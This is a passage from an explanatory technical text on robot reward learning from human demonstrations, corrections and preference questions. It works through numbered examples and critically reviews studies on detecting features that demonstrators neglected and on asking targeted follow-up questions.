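Here φᵢ is the total amount of feature i in the trajectory, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how reliably they acted on it. If βᵢ is the same for every feature, this reduces to the ordinary model.

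Suppose the person can either keep the cup upright or tilt it, and either keep clear of the laptop or pass near it, which makes four possible trajectories. Keeping the cup upright earns 1 point, and passing near the laptop loses 2. The person watches the cup closely (β = 3) and ignores the laptop (β = 0), so they keep the cup upright in e³/(e³ + 1), or 95%, of their demonstrations and keep clear of the laptop in half of them. Each upright trajectory has a probability of 47.6%, and each tilted one has a probability of 2.4%.

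A second person is equally careful about both features but doesn't mind being near the laptop (θ = 0). The laptop's term is again zero, so all four probabilities are unchanged. No number of demonstrations can distinguish inattention from indifference, because the probabilities depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ.

Partial inattention causes the same problem, since a strong preference with a low β fits the data as well as a weak one with a high β. Giving each feature its own β describes a distracted person better than using a single β, but demonstrations alone can't determine those values. An error in a single β often only rescales all the weights, while an error in the laptop's β changes the laptop's weight relative to the cup's and so may change which path the robot takes.

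### Testing how much each feature varies

Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies across demonstrations. Distance from the laptop, for example, will vary more when the person isn't thinking about it than when they are trying to keep it at 30 cm. Their method, ambiguity-sensitive querying (ASQ), finds the features that vary too much and queries the person about them.

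How much is too much depends on the feature. A spread of 10 cm may be large for the cup's height above the table and small for its distance from a person, so the method needs to know what attention and inattention normally look like. Merker and colleagues find this out by simulation:

1. They simulate a demonstrator for every combination of attended and ignored features. With four features there are 16 combinations, and the demonstrator attends to the laptop in eight of them. In the robot-arm task, attended features have a β of 80 and ignored ones a β of 0.
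2. Each simulated demonstrator gives 20 demonstrations. The researchers repeatedly draw ten of these at random and calculate the variance of each feature.
3. They sort the variances by whether the demonstrator was attending to the feature, and fit a chi-squared distribution to each group. These two curves are the feature's *reference distributions*.

The method then calculates the same variances for ten real demonstrations and compares them with the curves.

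Suppose the true variance of the laptop distance is 0.01 m² if the person attends to it and 0.04 m² if they don't, which are standard deviations of 10 and 20 cm. For ten demonstrations with a sample variance of s², the chi-squared likelihood of a true variance v is proportional to

v^(−4.5) × exp(−4.5 × s²/v)

The 4.5 is half of nine, the number of degrees of freedom in ten measurements. If attention and inattention seemed equally likely beforehand, an s² of 0.03 makes the probability of inattention 49/50, or 98%, because the likelihood is 49 times as high for v = 0.04 as for v = 0.01. With an s² of 0.012, the ratio is only 0.11 and the probability is 10%.

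The two explanations are equally likely when s² is about 0.0185. If the method flags every feature whose s² is above that value, it will wrongly flag about 5% of attended features and miss about 10% of neglected ones. With five demonstrations instead of ten, these rates rise to 12% and 24%. Ten is therefore a reasonable number of demonstrations for a difference this large.

The method handles several features at once by calculating a probability for every possible set of neglected features. It assumes that the variances are independent given which features the person attended to, so it can multiply their likelihoods. If the laptop has a 98% probability of neglect and the cup's tilt has 10%, the most probable set contains only the laptop, at 88%, and the set containing both is at 10%.

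Each figure is the probability that the person didn't control the feature, for whatever reason. Someone who doesn't care about a feature produces the same scatter as someone who is distracted, so the variance test can only identify features to ask the person about.

### Leaving out features that don't matter

Features that nobody cares about also vary widely. If there is an apple on the table, its distance from the arm will probably fail the variance test, and a robot that asks about apples, forks and bowls wastes the person's attention. The number of possible sets of features also doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight.

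Merker and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.2, decide which features were relevant. They described the task and asked about one feature at a time. The model was to answer 1 only if a typical person would expect ignoring the feature to commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and 0 if this was unclear. They then applied the variance test only to the features marked 1.

This filter uses general knowledge about what people want to separate indifference from inattention before anyone asks the person. That is sensible for laptops and apples, but it can't identify an individual preference, and the instruction to answer 0 in unclear cases makes it likely to exclude unusual ones. If someone wants the arm to stay away from a bowl because it is an heirloom, the robot will never ask about the bowl. The description also made the experiment's choices fairly easy by including that the cup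 was fragile and might slip, and that a person was right next to the table.

### What the simulations found

The main simulation used a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup across a cluttered table. The four relevant features were distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and how upright the cup was. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more that focused on whatever the robot asked about.

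Merker and colleagues compared ASQ with two methods that chose at random which features to ask about. One made a new choice before each extra demonstration, and the other kept its first choice throughout. They also included an *oracle*, which was given the neglected features, to show how well a perfect test would do. To score a learned reward, they took the 20 of 10,000 test trajectories that it ranked highest and averaged their true rewards. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

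When one feature was neglected, ASQ outperformed the random methods in all four cases and came close to the oracle. When that feature was the laptop, the person or the cup's angle, ASQ recovered the reward faster and ended with a higher score. When it was height above the table, however, the learned reward scored well before the robot had asked anything. Trajectories that do well on the other three features can happen to stay low as well. A neglected feature therefore doesn't always lead to bad behaviour, at least in situations like those in the data.

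ASQ also kept its advantage for all six pairs of neglected features, though the size of the gain varied. The researchers then added distances from an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as features, none of which the simulated person cared about. When the language model filtered the features, ASQ did at least as well as the random methods in every case. In a separate task on a 5 × 5 grid with only two features, it matched the oracle.

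The random methods are weak baselines, though. With one neglected feature out of four, a random question is about the right one a quarter of the time, and with one out of eight, an eighth of the time. The comparison with the oracle is more informative, because ASQ could approach the oracle's performance only by identifying the neglected features most of the time or by choosing others that worked nearly as well.

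A larger concern is that the simulated demonstrators had β set to exactly zero for the feature they neglected. The researchers call this conservative, because a real person who concentrates on one feature would still control the others to some extent. That is a fair description of the extra demonstrations, but setting β to zero also makes neglect easier to detect, because the reference distributions come from simulated demonstrators with the same setting. A real person may pay some attention to the laptop. If this gave a true variance of 0.02 in the earlier example, the sample variance would exceed the threshold of 0.0185 only about half the time.

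### When low variance is misleading

The variance test assumes that if a feature varies little across demonstrations, the person controlled it. Merker and colleagues name physical difficulty as one cause of poor demonstrations, but their test can miss it. Suppose the arm can hold the cup upright only on a path that passes 5 cm from the laptop. The distances might be 4, 5, 5, 6 and 5 cm, a smaller spread than most attentive people would produce, so the test treats the feature as well demonstrated. This is a serious gap, though it is inferred from how the test works, not from an experiment. The sign of trouble is the average distance, but nobody can say that 5 cm is wrong without some idea of what the person would prefer. A second layout or a different control device could expose the problem, as it could a mistake that all the demonstrators share.

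A laptop that always stands at the far edge of the table causes a similar problem. If the reference distributions come from simulations with the laptop in the middle, the small spread in the demonstrations will look like careful attention to the laptop. If the reference distributions come from the same layout as the demonstrations, the two distributions will be narrow and nearly identical, so the test will leave the prior probability unchanged. The second outcome is better because it at least shows that the data are uninformative.

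Merker and colleagues list the assumption that features are independent among the method's limitations, and correlated features break it. If the only path clear of the laptop also runs at a fixed distance from the person, someone who thinks only about the laptop will hold both distances steady, and the test will count both as attended. Correlation can also make the method overconfident. Suppose the list includes distance to the laptop and distance to its charger, which sits beside it. If each variance favours neglect by 49 to 1, the method multiplies the two ratios and gets about 2,400 to 1, although the second measurement adds almost no information.

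A person's attention can also shift during a demonstration, but the method assigns each feature one status for the whole session. In the example with variances of 0.01 and 0.04, suppose the person loses track of the laptop for a tenth of each run, and that the parts of the run contribute independently to the variance in proportion to their length. The overall variance is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.013, which the test would flag only about 17% of the time. The lapse could easily happen just as the cup passes the laptop. Testing each part of the trajectory separately would help, but would require a reference distribution for each part and demonstrations that are aligned in time.

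High variance can also mislead. When the robot in Merker and colleagues' user study drew participants' attention to the laptop by naming it, the standard deviation of their average distances rose from 0.062 to 0.137, apparently because some showed a safe working distance and others moved as far away as they could. The test is therefore more reliable on one person's demonstrations than on several people's combined.

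### Reading corrections one feature at a time

A person who neglected the laptop while demonstrating may notice it when the robot carries the cup, because they no longer have to control the arm. They can then push the arm away from the laptop. This correction is evidence about a feature that the demonstrations left undetermined, but people rarely change only one feature when they push a robot.

Andrea Bajcsy, Anca Dragan and two researchers from Rice University addressed this in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) summarises. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) sets out the method in detail. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends the rest of its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wanted. It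 then updates its weights:

new θ = old θ + α × (features of the wanted path − features of the planned path)

The learning rate α sets how much a correction changes the weights. Suppose a push adds 0.6 to the distance from the laptop and accidentally adds 0.2 to the cup's tilt, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is 0.5, the weight on distance rises by 0.3 and the weight on tilt by 0.1, so the learned reward now favors tilting the cup. The one-at-a-time method updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, here the distance.

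In simulation, the two methods behaved identically when the simulated person's corrections were perfect. When they were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards the person, the person had to intervene in an average of 5.24 time steps with the ordinary update and 3.56 with the one-at-a-time update.

Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm carrying a cup. When both the cup's angle and its height above the table were wrong, the one-at-a-time method learned a more accurate reward. When only the height was wrong, it preserved the cup's angle better but learned the height significantly less well. Perhaps pushes meant to lower the cup sometimes changed its angle more, so the method ignored the change in height. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, but it didn't significantly reduce the force people used or the time they spent correcting the arm.

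The participants had seen the path they were supposed to teach, but someone at home has to decide whether a path is bad enough to justify pushing the arm. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), a study of 60 people, identifies three assumptions behind earlier methods: that people correct a robot only when its objective differs significantly from theirs, that they can predict accurately when a correction is needed, and that they trade precision against physical effort. If any of these fails, a robot can't safely treat no correction as approval. A person may let the arm pass close to the laptop because pushing it is tiring, or because they expect it to turn away in time.

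### When the feature isn't on the list

The variance test and the one-at-a-time update both need the distance to the laptop as a listed feature. Without it, a learner may attribute the person's behaviour to another feature. In the example from *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023), a person pushes the arm aside so that the coffee doesn't pass above the laptop, and a robot with no suitable feature attributes the push to the wrong one. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the usual methods infer which of the candidate rewards is right without checking whether any of them is.

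A better sign of a missing feature is a correction that seems wasteful. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, compare the person's push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the known features:

β is proportional to 1 / (size of actual push² − size of smallest push²)

In this formula, β measures confidence that the known features can explain the push. Suppose the robot knows only about height and tilt. The person pushes the arm sideways with a force of 5 units, which also raises it slightly, and an upward push of 1 unit would have raised it just as much. The difference between the squared forces is 25 − 1 = 24, so β is proportional to 1/24, or about 0.04. If the person had pushed upwards with a force of 1.5 units, the difference would be 1.25 and β would be proportional to 1/1.25, or 0.8. If β is below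 a chosen threshold, the robot doesn't update its reward and asks the person to teach it a new feature.

A clumsy push can also look wasteful, so a low β doesn't prove that a feature is missing. But a false alarm does little harm, because the robot asks an unnecessary question instead of learning something wrong.

Bobu and colleagues had already proposed teaching the missing feature separately in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), arguing that nobody can list in advance everything a person might care about. The person teaches the feature by giving *feature traces*. For the laptop, they hold the arm directly above it and move the arm away until they are comfortable with the distance. Every state in the trace should then be closer to the laptop than the states after it. A trace of 31 states yields 465 ordered pairs, and a neural network learns the feature from them with the same Bradley–Terry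 formula that T-REX applies to trajectories. The training also encourages the feature to have the same high value at the start of every trace and the same low value at the end.

Four traces from an expert using a real arm were enough to learn distance to the laptop or height above the table well. More complicated features, such as one that penalised passing between two objects, needed more traces. In an online study, 12 people without experience of the method taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer in accuracy to an expert's than to random ones. The difference in accuracy from the expert's features was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with 12 participants this doesn't show that they taught as well as the expert.

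The researchers also tested the rewards the robot learned after an expert taught it a missing feature. In three tasks, these rewards generalised better than those from a neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL, even though the demonstrations for that method contained about twice as many states as the traces. The results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

This approach suits a person who knows what the robot has overlooked. The novices were told which features to teach, so their results don't show that people can name a missing feature unaided. But naming one is easier when the robot asks after a correction, because the person has just pushed the arm for a reason.

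### Saying which features matter

People can also say what they care about while they demonstrate. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". In its task, a state consists of 19 numbers that describe the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the table, the laptop and a person. A language model reads the instruction and produces a *mask*, which marks each number as relevant or irrelevant.

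The learner then trains a neural-network reward to minimise

IRL loss + λ × masking loss

The IRL loss measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations, and λ sets the weight of the masking loss. To calculate the masking loss, the learner adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and measures how much the reward changes. Suppose the instruction mentions only the laptop. If changing the person's position alters the reward by 0.3, the masking loss grows by 0.3. Changing the laptop's position doesn't add to the loss, even if it alters the reward, because that position is relevant.

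The masking loss only discourages the reward from depending on numbers that the language model marked as irrelevant, so strong evidence in the demonstrations can still overcome a mistake in the mask. Replacing those numbers with zero would be simpler, but if the language model wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant, the reward could never depend on it.

Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulation with five features, each of which a person could like, dislike or ignore. They scored the learned rewards by how often these ranked the better of two trajectories higher. Masked IRL scored up to 15% better than an earlier method that gave the reward network the instruction but no mask, and it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. On a real robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 sets of preferences. The gap between the chosen trajectories and the best available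 ones was on average 45% smaller with Masked IRL than with the earlier method. With perfect masks it was 59% smaller, so the language model's errors reduced the gain.

Instructions are often vague. If someone says only "Stay away", the method shows a language model the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks what the person was avoiding. The model's suggestions included the correct interpretation 76.4% of the time. The next table shows how accurate the masks were. *Precision* is the share of numbers marked relevant that were in fact relevant, and *recall* is the share of relevant numbers that the mask included.

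| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Vague, then clarified | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |

Clarifying the instruction removed many irrelevant numbers from the masks, but it didn't reduce omissions. Recall fell slightly, though within the margin of error. For a robot carrying coffee, leaving the laptop out of the mask is usually worse than including a fork. "Stay away" is also hard to clarify when the person forgot about the laptop while demonstrating, because their path may be no farther from it than the shortest path is.

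A clear instruction provides information that demonstrations can't. If the person says that the laptop matters, its weight isn't zero, so erratic distances from it must have a cause other than indifference. The mask doesn't specify how large the weight is, so the learner still has to infer that from the demonstrations or from what it learned about similar instructions from other people.

The method is riskier when the instruction is incomplete. Hwang and colleagues generated the simulated instructions from the true preferences, so the instructions never omitted a feature that mattered. A real person who is concentrating on the cup may say only "Keep the cup upright". The language model would then probably mark the laptop's position as irrelevant, and the masking loss would train the reward to ignore it.

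## Asking the person for what is missing

A robot that has too little evidence about the laptop can ask the person for more. It can request another demonstration that focuses on the laptop, or it can show two trajectories and ask which one the person prefers. A demonstration shows a whole path, but the person has to move the arm again and may find it as hard as before. Choosing between two trajectories takes little effort, but each answer contains at most one bit of information. Finding out which of 16 possible distances someone prefers would therefore take at least four answers, even if they never made a mistake.

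### Starting with demonstrations and refining with questions

Earlier methods combined demonstrations with answers to questions without first working out which features the person had neglected. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) introduced one such method, DemPref, in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) developed it further in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. According to the Stanford AI Lab, where the work began, answers to questions are more accurate than demonstrations but less informative, so DemPref uses demonstrations to narrow down the plausible rewards and questions to settle the details.

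DemPref keeps a probability for every possible set of weights θ. The demonstrations determine the starting probabilities, and each answer updates them by Bayes' rule:

new P(θ) is proportional to old P(θ) × P(answer | θ)

The last factor is the Bradley–Terry formula for the two trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues set β to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for answers in most of their experiments, so a clumsy demonstration shifts the starting probabilities only a little.

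In simulation, one demonstration and ten questions gave DemPref as accurate a reward as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with a robot arm. Starting with three demonstrations instead of one helped in the first two tasks but slowed learning with the arm. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the lower quality of the arm demonstrations, which made the learner more confident in the wrong weights. DemPref can adjust for poor demonstrations only by discounting all of their features, including the ones the person controlled well.

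Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They steered it from a keyboard, which many found difficult. Each person used ordinary IRL with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. They judged the DemPref robot significantly better at the task. In several cases the IRL robot had learned to avoid the block so strongly that it didn't try to reach the goal when the block was closer to the robot.

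People didn't rate DemPref as easier to use, though. The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or 11 minutes for all 15, and one participant found it hard to tell what the questions were about. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) warns that a learner combining the two kinds of evidence may forget, or never use, information that only the demonstrations contain.

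### What makes a good question

The version of DemPref in that study chose questions by *volume removal*, which favours pairs of trajectories for which the robot assigns both answers equal probability. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question showing the same trajectory twice therefore gets the highest possible score, even though the answer contains no information.

They replaced it with *information gain*:

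gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the robot knew the weights

The subtracted part measures how hard the question is for the person. If someone barely prefers one option to the other, their answer is close to a coin toss even when their preferences are known.

Suppose a person's weight on passing near the laptop is equally likely to be −2 (they care) or 0 (they are indifferent). The robot asks them to choose between two equally steady paths, one clear of the laptop and one that passes near it in a single state. With β = 1, a person who cares picks the clear path 88% of the time, and an indifferent person picks it 50% of the time. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is 0.89 bits and would average 0.76 bits if it knew the weight, so it can expect to gain 0.13 bits of information about the weight by asking. If the near path stays close to the laptop for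 three states, a person who cares picks the clear path 99.8% of the time and the expected gain rises to 0.30 bits. If the robot shows the same path twice, both uncertainties are 1 bit and the expected gain is zero.

The rule therefore tends to select questions whose options people can tell apart. In user studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on the real arm, participants found information-gain questions significantly easier than volume-removal questions.

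The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. If each question carries a penalty, the robot should stop once even the best question's penalty exceeds its information gain. After five answers in favour of the clear path, the single-state question above has an information gain of only 0.03 bits. With a penalty of 0.05 bits per question, the robot would ask a different question worth more than 0.05 bits, or stop if there were none.

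Bıyık and colleagues also proved that, under their model, collecting the demonstrations first yields at least as much information as asking the questions first, because the robot can use the demonstrations to choose its questions. In simulation, this order was consistently but only slightly better.

*Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that questions that are informative for the robot may seem arbitrary and misleading to people. Someone who has carefully shown the robot how to hold the cup, and then sees two trajectories that both tilt it, may reasonably conclude that the robot has learned nothing about tilting.

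### Another demonstration, aimed at the laptop

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues have the robot name the feature it is unsure about and ask for demonstrations that focus on it. The robot then has two sets of demonstrations in which the person was paying attention to different things. If it pooled them without accounting for that difference, it would treat the person's lapses in each set as evidence about what they want.

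The method therefore gives each set its own list of rationality coefficients, while both sets share the same reward weights. The loss for one set is

log Z − average of (β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + … + βₖθₖφₖ)

where the average runs over the demonstrations in the set, and Z is the sum of the exponential of the same expression over all available trajectories. The total loss averages the two sets' losses in proportion to their sizes. For the original demonstrations, β is low for the neglected feature and high for the rest. For the new ones it is high for the feature the robot named and low for the rest.

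Suppose a person gives 20 demonstrations while watching the cup, then 10 more after the robot asks about the laptop. The high β is 3 and the low β is 0.

| | Cup upright | Clear of the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| New demonstrations | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Learned weight, pooled | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Learned weight, β set by feature | 0.98 | 0.73 |

When β is set separately for each feature, the cup's weight comes only from the original demonstrations and is ln(19/1)/3. The laptop's weight comes only from the new ones and is ln(9/1)/3, which makes the laptop about three quarters as important as the cup. Pooling the two sets gives weights of ln(25/5)/3 for the cup and ln(19/11)/3 for the laptop, which makes the laptop only about a third as important.

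The new demonstrations can also distinguish a person who wasn't paying attention to the laptop from one who didn't care about it, which the original ones cannot. A person who doesn't mind the arm being near the laptop would probably keep the arm away from it in only about half of the new demonstrations too, and the laptop's weight would stay near zero.

The result depends on the assumed values of β. If the person's real β for the laptop in the new demonstrations is 1.5 instead of 3, the learned weight is half what it should be, and the robot will give up too much distance to keep the cup level. Merker and colleagues tuned the high and low values on simulated people, so the values don't describe any particular person.

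### Where the improvement came from

Merker and colleagues tested the requests on 12 people who guided a real robot arm by hand. The participants heard all four goals in advance: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from electronics and people. Each person then gave demonstrations under three conditions. In the *unguided* condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the *rollout* condition, it first performed the task as it had learned it. In the *explanation* condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about, the distance to a person in one task and to the laptop in the other.

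The learner combined each person's three new demonstrations per task with a fixed set of earlier ones. The researchers then measured the change in the true reward of the robot's chosen trajectories, as a fraction of the range across all test trajectories. The reward rose by 0.021 with an explanation, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after a rollout. The explanation condition differed significantly from the other two, but its gain was only about 2% of the range.

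Only the explanation condition used a separate β for each feature, because the other conditions gave the learner no grounds for assuming what the person was attending to. When the researchers treated the explained demonstrations like any others, the reward fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When they applied the per-feature weighting in all three conditions, the explanation condition still had the best average, but the differences were no longer significant.

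Most of the measured gain therefore came from the weighting. The explanation still has a use, since without it the learner would have to guess which feature the person had in mind. But the study provides little evidence that the explained demonstrations were better in themselves. The average distance from the laptop was nearly the same in all conditions, at 0.380 with an explanation, 0.378 unguided and 0.360 after a rollout. Participants also interpreted the request in different ways.

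A useful further test would be to lower β for the laptop in the original demonstrations and treat every feature equally in the new ones. This would rely only on the robot's diagnosis, without assuming how the person responded to the request. If it worked nearly as well, the robot could benefit from unguided demonstrations too.

The explanation did change how people handled the features it didn't mention. When the robot named the distance to a person, the spread of participants' average distances from the laptop was 3.4 times as large as in the unguided condition, and the spread in the mug's angle was 1.9 times as large. When it named the laptop, the spread in the mug's angle doubled. This supports giving each feature its own β, because people evidently controlled some features less tightly while concentrating on another. It is weaker evidence that people *cannot* control everything at once,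 since the experimenter had told them to focus only on what the robot didn't understand. The spreads also measure differences between participants' averages, so they may partly reflect different ideas of what to do with the other features.

The explanation didn't make demonstrating noticeably easier. Average workload on the NASA-TLX was 25.6 out of 100 with an explanation, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after a rollout, and the differences were not significant. People still had to move the same arm the same number of times. Five participants preferred the explanation, five the rollout and two the unguided request. One who preferred the rollout found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start from scratch. But after rollouts, people often misidentified the feature the robot had got wrong.

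### Questions that start from what the demonstrations missed

Asking for another demonstration means more work for someone who has already struggled to demonstrate the task. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use the same diagnosis to choose preference questions instead.

Ordinary preference learning, as in DemPref, starts from what the demonstrations suggested, which can waste many questions. Suppose a person watching the cup keeps clear of the laptop in five demonstrations and passes near it in five. A learner that sets β to 1 for every feature, and initially gives equal probability to weights of −2 and 0 on nearness, now assigns a 99% probability to the person not caring. Each time the person answers a question by choosing the clear path, the odds that they do care are multiplied by 0.88/0.5 = 1.76. It takes eight such answers in a row for the learner to assign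 more than a 50% probability to the person caring. If it had ignored the demonstrations' evidence about the laptop and started from even odds, the same eight answers would have raised that probability to 99%.

Merker and colleagues remove this false evidence with an *informed prior*. They first summarise the evidence from the demonstrations as a normal distribution over the weights, with an average and a spread for each weight. They then adjust the distribution according to whether the demonstrations showed a feature well, neglected it, or included it although it is irrelevant to the task. The next table gives an example, with standard deviations after the ± signs.

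| Feature | Weight suggested by the demonstrations | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cup upright (well shown) | 0.80 ± 0.10 | 0.80 ± 0.10 |
| Distance from the laptop (neglected) | 0.05 ± 0.10 | flat |
| Distance from an apple (irrelevant) | 0.20 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 0.10 |

A flat prior makes all values of the weights equally likely, as long as their squares add up to at most 1. The prior on the apple's weight keeps it near zero, because the demonstrations may have passed the apple at a steady distance by coincidence.

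A language model decides which features are irrelevant by voting ten times on each one. The strength of the pull towards zero is

share of votes for "irrelevant" × typical precision of the well-shown weights

where precision is 1 divided by the variance. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the precision is 100. A unanimous vote then gives the apple a standard deviation of 0.10, and a vote of six to four gives 1/√60, or 0.13. A narrow majority therefore holds the weight almost as close to zero as a unanimous one does.

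The robot then chooses questions by information gain, as Bıyık and colleagues do. It already has a fairly definite weight for the cup and the apple, so the most informative pairs are usually those that differ in distance from the laptop. The robot therefore needs no separate rule to direct its questions towards the neglected feature.

Merker and colleagues tested this with simulated people in two scenes. In one, an arm carried a coffee cup near a laptop and a person, and in the other, an arm carried a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the ten initial demonstrations neglected one or two of the relevant ones. Averaged over all 20 combinations, reward was 13.0% higher with the informed prior than with the ordinary method after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions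 in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Shrinking the irrelevant weights without flattening the neglected ones helped, but less than doing both. Much of the improvement therefore came from discarding false evidence about neglected features. Approximating the demonstrations' evidence with a normal distribution and changing nothing else did worse than the ordinary method, so the changes to individual features had to make up for that loss.

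Mistakes in the diagnosis cause mistakes in the prior. If the variance test wrongly flags the height above the table, the learner discards good evidence about that feature and starts with an average weight of zero for it. In the simulations, this lowered the reward until the person's answers had replaced the lost information.

### When attention stays on one feature

The robot can also tell the person which feature to consider when answering, such as distance from the laptop. The learner then sets β to zero for every other feature, so it treats the answer as evidence about that feature alone. This assumes that people follow the instruction. If one path stays clear of the laptop but tilts the cup, and the person picks the path nearer the laptop to avoid a spill, the learner will wrongly infer that they prefer paths near the laptop.

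In simulation, even when people answered exactly as asked, the reward rose quickly over the first few explained questions and then declined if the demonstrations had neglected one feature. The answers kept adding information about that feature but none about how to balance it against the others. Since the squared weights can't add up to more than 1, raising the laptop's weight eventually forces the others down. For example, if the cup's weight starts at 0.8 and the answers raise the laptop's from 0 to 0.8, the cup's can then be at most 0.6, although nobody has said anything about the cup.

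When two features were neglected, the decline didn't appear, and explained questions did about as well as unexplained ones. A sensible remedy is to start with questions about the laptop alone and later ask the person to weigh everything. Merker and colleagues suggest this but leave open when the robot should switch and whether changing the instructions would confuse people.

### How people answered

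Twelve people took part in a study of the questions, which used the coffee scene on a screen. They answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The demonstrations had neglected the laptop in one task and the distance to a person in the other. Each participant tried all four combinations of prior (ordinary or informed) and explanation (with or without).

After ten questions, the informed prior and the explanation had each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than either did alone. Explanations made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. They also reduced average workload from about 25 to about 17, which the explanations in the demonstration study did not do. But participants didn't significantly prefer them overall. Some liked knowing what to look at, while others wanted to balance the features themselves.

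The benefit of adding explanations to the ordinary prior is surprising, because in simulation the combination eventually did worse than the prior alone. One likely reason is that the simulated people could weigh every feature reliably without help. Real people comparing two moving arms probably can't, so telling them to watch the laptop may make their answers more consistent.

The study is good evidence that people can answer these questions usefully, but it covers only part of the process. The demonstrations came from a simulated person who completely ignored one feature, not from the participants, and for each task every participant started from the same set. Participants also heard the goals and watched three examples of good behaviour before answering, so the learned reward had to match the researchers' goals, not the participants' wishes. In both this study and the one with demonstrations,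 the researchers supplied the neglected feature instead of relying on the variance test to find it.

Merker and colleagues compared the workload ratings for explained questions with those for explained demonstrations in their earlier study. Each group had 12 people.

| NASA-TLX rating | Questions | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

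Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant. As expected, clicking a button takes less strength than moving a robot arm, but the result matters for someone who finds the arm heavy or the reach awkward. There is no good evidence that answering questions is easier in other respects. The two studies also used separate groups, which did different amounts of work. One group answered 20 questions per condition, and the other gave six demonstrations.

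### Choosing which request to make

Before making either request, the robot could ask whether the laptop matters at all. Merker and colleagues propose this as an extension of their demonstration method. If the person said no, the robot could skip both requests, but after a yes it would still have to find out how much distance the person wants and what they would give up for it.

If the laptop does matter, it is usually better for the robot to ask the person to choose between two trajectories next, provided that it can show two that differ mainly in distance from the laptop and the person can see the difference. Choosing avoids the physical difficulty that may have spoiled the original demonstrations. The robot should show the options on a screen, because carrying real coffee past the laptop risks a spill. Showing only safe options isn't a full solution, since Merker and colleagues note that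 a reward learned from such data tends to score bad behaviour too highly.

Another demonstration makes more sense when the robot can't produce a suitable pair to compare, or when the person has in mind a particular distance or way of moving that would take many comparisons to identify. But the person must be able to perform it. If the arm can't pass well clear of the laptop without tilting the cup, the person should be given an easier layout or a different control device before being asked for another demonstration.

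Sometimes the robot's surroundings limit the questions it can ask. Merker and colleagues also tried their method on a robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen with a stove and a cat. The kitchen was small, so few of the available trajectories stayed clear of both, and questions that could teach the robot to balance the two were rare. *CRED* (2026) chooses the surroundings for each question along with the trajectories. For the coffee robot, this could mean moving the laptop to the middle of a simulated table, so that the robot could pass either close to it or far from it.

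The evidence for this rule is limited, because neither study gave the same people both requests and compared the resulting rewards. The robot also has to name the right feature. Suppose the variance test flags the height above the table when the person actually neglected the laptop. The explanation then directs the person's attention to the height, and the learner discounts every other feature when it interprets their answers, so asking more questions about the height won't correct the reward's weight on the laptop. Until the diagnosis has proved reliable with real people, the robot should include some questions that don't name a feature, so that a person who notices the laptop can still base their answer on it.

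## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

The reward learned from the demonstrations, rankings and questions fits most of what the person showed and said, but it may still be wrong about behaviour that nobody showed. A policy trained on it will favour whatever behaviour scores highest. Five checks can expose errors in the reward before the robot carries real coffee. It makes sense to start with those that need only recordings, because the others need a trained policy.

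### Accuracy on unseen comparisons

The easiest check is to set aside some ranked recordings before training and count how often the learned reward gives the preferred recording the higher return. These should be whole recordings, because two excerpts from the same recording are too alike for one to be a fair test of a reward trained on the other.

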